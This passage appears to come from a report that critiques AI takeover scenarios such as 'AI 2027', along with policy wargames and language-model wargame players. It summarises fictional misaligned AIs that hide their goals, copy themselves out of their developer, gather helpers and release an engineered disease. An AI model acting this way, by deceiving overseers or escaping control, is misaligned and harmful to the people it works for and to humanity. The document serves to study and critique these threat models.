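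#### Defenders with strong AI of their own

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticised this part of the story in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argues that the scenario lets the leading AI become vastly more capable while everybody else's defences barely improve. He expects a world with the technology to design a perfect plague to also have better air filters, faster disease detection, quicker vaccines and stronger computer security. People could also have AI systems on their own devices to warn them of manipulation.

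This is a good objection to scenarios in which an AI attacks a world full of independent defenders. It is less convincing against the race ending, because Consensus-1 already runs both countries' weapons and factories by the time it attacks, and would probably run the vaccine laboratories too. Buterin's defences would help most if people installed them before that point and did not depend on the leading AI to design or operate them. Air filters have an advantage because people can test them without understanding the AI.

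Defenders also need AI that is close to the attacker's in ability, or a head start with AI that is good enough. Elara-3 meets the first condition in the AI Futures Project's scenario of competing companies, where it is one month behind. If AI progress is slow, many organisations are likely to have good defensive systems in time, but if it is as fast as in *AI 2027*, a system six months out of date may be no use against the newest one. Much of Buterin's disagreement with *AI 2027* is therefore about speed.

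### How Beijing and Washington behave

The race ending of "AI 2027" depends on China stealing a model and racing until late 2027, and on the US refusing a treaty when China offers one. If either government acts differently, the AI loses much of its opportunity to exploit their rivalry. The assumption that the US government is overconfident is therefore as important as the assumption that Agent-4 is misaligned.

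In Intelligence Rising, players choose what governments do, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that many of their mostly Western players were much more comfortable playing Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. They add that confidence may not mean accuracy, so players may have misjudged the Western roles too. In around a third of the most recent games, the need for chips was the main factor in China's actions towards Taiwan, and Chinese forces seized the island's chip factories. This could reflect a real incentive or what Western players have read about Taiwan. Running more games with similar players would not show which explanation is right.

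Participants at an AGI panel described by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) considered China essential to any American AI strategy but warned against treating the competition as a simple or symmetric race. This matters because the models and games often give both sides the same aim. If one country mainly wants superintelligence and the other mainly wants useful AI in its factories and hospitals, the first can slow down without letting the second reach superintelligence first.

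Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, makes a stronger criticism in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argues that there is little evidence that China is making a national effort to race to superintelligence, and that American companies and commentators have used that idea to oppose regulation and justify haste. He and the philosopher Stephen Cave had earlier warned that talk of an AI race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it encourages governments to neglect safety and see each other as enemies.

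Scenarios and games could contribute to this. An official who plays Two Moonshots spends two hours responding to a huge Chinese programme that RAND invented, and may then find it easier to believe that a real one exists. If American officials speed up their own programme as a result, Chinese officials will have a reason to do the same, and the scenario will seem accurate.

Defenders of the scenarios can reply that some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, openly aim at AGI, and that a government's present policy is a poor guide to what it will do once AI is far more powerful. Forecasters who expect a race also need to be able to write about it, and the AI Futures Project has since published a scenario of cooperation, which gives officials an alternative to consider. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't address the concern about invented intelligence reports. Designers could address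 it by running the same exercise with a Chinese programme in some sessions, a false rumour of one in others and neither in the rest.

The governments' conduct in 2026 fits neither picture well. Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk about AI incidents, which the leaders in *AI 2027* never manage to do in time, but neither government has accepted a limit on development.

### Does rivalry do the work?

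Some AI takeover scenarios depend little on great-power rivalry. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic. Sable develops goals its developers did not intend and hides them. It gets copies of itself out of the company, acquires money and human helpers, and releases an engineered disease that leaves people dependent on AI for treatment. Competitors give Galvanic a reason to hurry, but Sable wins by hiding and outsmarting people, and its success does not depend on conflict between the United States and China.

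Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anyone who builds superintelligence with methods like today's will lose control of it, whether or not a rival is close behind. On this view, rivalry mainly affects when the disaster happens and who causes it. Rivalry matters more in the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, where it leads the committee to keep using Agent-4 even after OpenBrain's staff notice that something is wrong with it.

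A small calculation shows where the two stories differ. Suppose a company has built a misaligned AI. If the staff notice the misalignment, they keep using the AI with probability 0.1 when there is no rival and 0.6 when a rival is close. If they don't notice, they keep using it whether or not there is a rival. These invented numbers give the following probabilities that the AI stays in use.

| Chance that the staff notice | No rival | Close rival |
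|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | 64% |
| 10% | 91% | 96% |

The rival more than triples the chance that the AI stays in use in the first row, which resembles *AI 2027*, but makes almost no difference in the second, which resembles the story of Sable. Rivalry can also shorten tests, which makes people less likely to notice. If a close rival halved the chance of noticing in the first row, from 90 to 45 per cent, the AI would stay in use 82 per cent of the time.

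Whether rivalry decides the ending therefore depends on whether a misaligned AI gives people a warning they can recognise. People noticed the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI responded by pausing some of its work. This is closer to the first row. But a system able to hide its goals would leave fewer such incidents, so the visible cases are a biased sample.

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere, and distrust between the United States and China is one of the main obstacles to that. If their view of Sable is right, it would be just as dangerous without the rivalry, but governments might find it easier to agree that nobody should build it.

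There is little direct evidence of how great-power rivalry affects the likelihood of losing control of AI. The exercises describe a mechanism but don't measure its effect. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) hypothesizes that other conflicts could make a loss of control more likely or more harmful by leading people to deploy poorly controlled systems, or give them dangerous powers, in settings where faults are hard to detect and correct. It calls this the most speculative of its three hypotheses because there is little historical or empirical evidence of how conflict affects the likelihood of losing control.

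### What the designers and players bring with them

The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising also helped design the game and wrote the study of it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators push the story in particular directions, partly without meaning to, and that all three are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. The three recruited new facilitators through their professional networks and regularly exchanged lessons, so their impressions are not independent.

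Professional wargamers sometimes have a separate group, called a white cell, rule on moves so that players have less reason to suspect the facilitator of steering the game. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator has to decide on the spot whether a hurried treaty holds or a blockade leads to war. A facilitator who believes that races end badly can be scrupulously fair and still be guided by that belief when judging which outcomes are realistic.

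The players were also a selected group. All five conference games took place at effective altruism events, and many people in that movement consider AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity. In at least 25 of the 43 games, most players were working in AI development or governance or training to do so. These players knew more about the subject than the public, but many had learned it from the same people and books as the designers.

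This selection could easily explain why players talk so much about catastrophe. It explains less well why no team delayed its final deployment for safety, since worried people should have been more willing to wait. The game's rules are a better explanation for that. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one team's gain tends to be another's loss, and they expect deception in such a game.

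RAND gets a different group of players because it chooses them for their careers, institutional experience and knowledge. But Smith and colleagues explain that every "Day After AGI" scenario has to be both an acute crisis and a step towards a transformative AI future, so no session can end with the players finding out that AI was less important than they had thought. The research's donors include Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, both major funders of work on AI risk. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings, but their money still makes researchers more likely to study this danger than some other.

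In an early account of the RAND exercises, after 52 sessions with nine scenarios, RAND researcher Rich Girven said the aim was preparedness rather than prediction. Like a fire drill, an exercise with a rogue AI can be useful without being evidence of how often the real event happens.

Time limits also push games towards a climax. A session has to finish in an afternoon, and players know roughly when it will end. This may help explain why agreements in Intelligence Rising come late and often fail. Real governments can also run out of time, but they don't know in advance when that will happen. A facilitator could remove this effect by rolling a die after each turn to decide whether the game continues, so a team that broke a treaty might have to keep playing and face the consequences.

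#### Why repetition is not confirmation

When the same thing happens in many games, it is less likely to be the result of an accident that varies from one game to the next, such as an unusually aggressive player or a lucky roll. But the repetition doesn't help rule out an error that all the games have in common.

Suppose that somebody wants to estimate how often a runner-up would attack the leader of an AI race. Random differences between games make any single game's result uncertain by 20 percentage points, and mistakes in the rules make all the results wrong by a typical 15 points in the same direction. The combined uncertainty after *n* games is

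√(15² + 20²/*n*).

A second team of designers with different beliefs would reduce the uncertainty more than any number of extra games with the first team. One game leaves an uncertainty of 25 points, 43 games reduce it to about 15.3, and a million would reduce it only to 15. If two teams with independently designed rules split the 43 games, the uncertainty would fall to about 11.

Few of the sources described here are independent in this sense. *AI 2027*, its sequels and the AI Futures Project's exercise all come from one group, and Clymer's story comes from the same small field. RAND's exercises have different designers and a different format, so agreement between them and Intelligence Rising is stronger evidence. But most of that agreement is about people, for example that they want expert advice and better information. RAND wrote the AI's behaviour into its briefings, so its sessions can't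 confirm any view of what an AI would do.

### Language models as players

The evidence so far is discouraging on whether language models can get round the problems of small samples and unrepresentative players. They seem promising because they cost little and can play the same game a thousand times.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave a crisis between American and Chinese ships near Taiwan to 214 national security experts in 48 teams, and had three OpenAI models simulate such teams. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 matched the frequency of the experts' choices on 16, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the newer models did not imitate the experts better. The simulated players hardly argued with one another, and describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices. A designer who asks a model to act as a Chinese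 official, to correct for using Western players, therefore can't assume that the instruction will have the intended effect.

These are old models, but newer ones have other problems. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing nuclear powers. Their reasoning was sophisticated, but even under acute pressure none ever chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw, which human leaders have sometimes done.

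In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected similar results from their game about a border dispute between two nuclear powers. In two versions, the models found ways to avoid war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The third explicitly instructed that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, so they can't say which difference mattered.

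If a line in the instructions can turn peace into nuclear war, the designer has at least as much influence with language models as with human players. Intelligence Rising gives its teams victory conditions, which alone might make a version with language models more violent. League and Dawson point out that games with people are also biased towards action, since players come to do something, whereas real officials often wait.

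*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares eight models in a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight became more aggressive when the instructions emphasised coercion and much less aggressive when they emphasised norms. Models from Chinese companies also behaved differently from Western ones. But a model's behaviour comes from its training data and its developer's choices, and nothing shows that a Chinese model playing China would judge situations as China's leaders do.

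*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier models follow extreme policies in idealised races to develop AI, while people vary more. Designers hope extra players will add variety, but if a thousand simulated committees all reason in nearly the same way, their votes on Agent-4 are closer to one independent opinion than to a thousand.

Using an AI model as the facilitator would raise the same difficulty, because its own assumptions about the world would shape every ruling. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) proposes applying the traditional methods of wargame adjudication to evaluations in which an AI is the judge.

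Language models could still help identify which assumptions matter. A designer could keep the same models as players, change only the size of the lead or the wording of the victory conditions, and see whether the ending changed. This would measure how sensitive the game is to its rules without assuming that the models behave like presidents.
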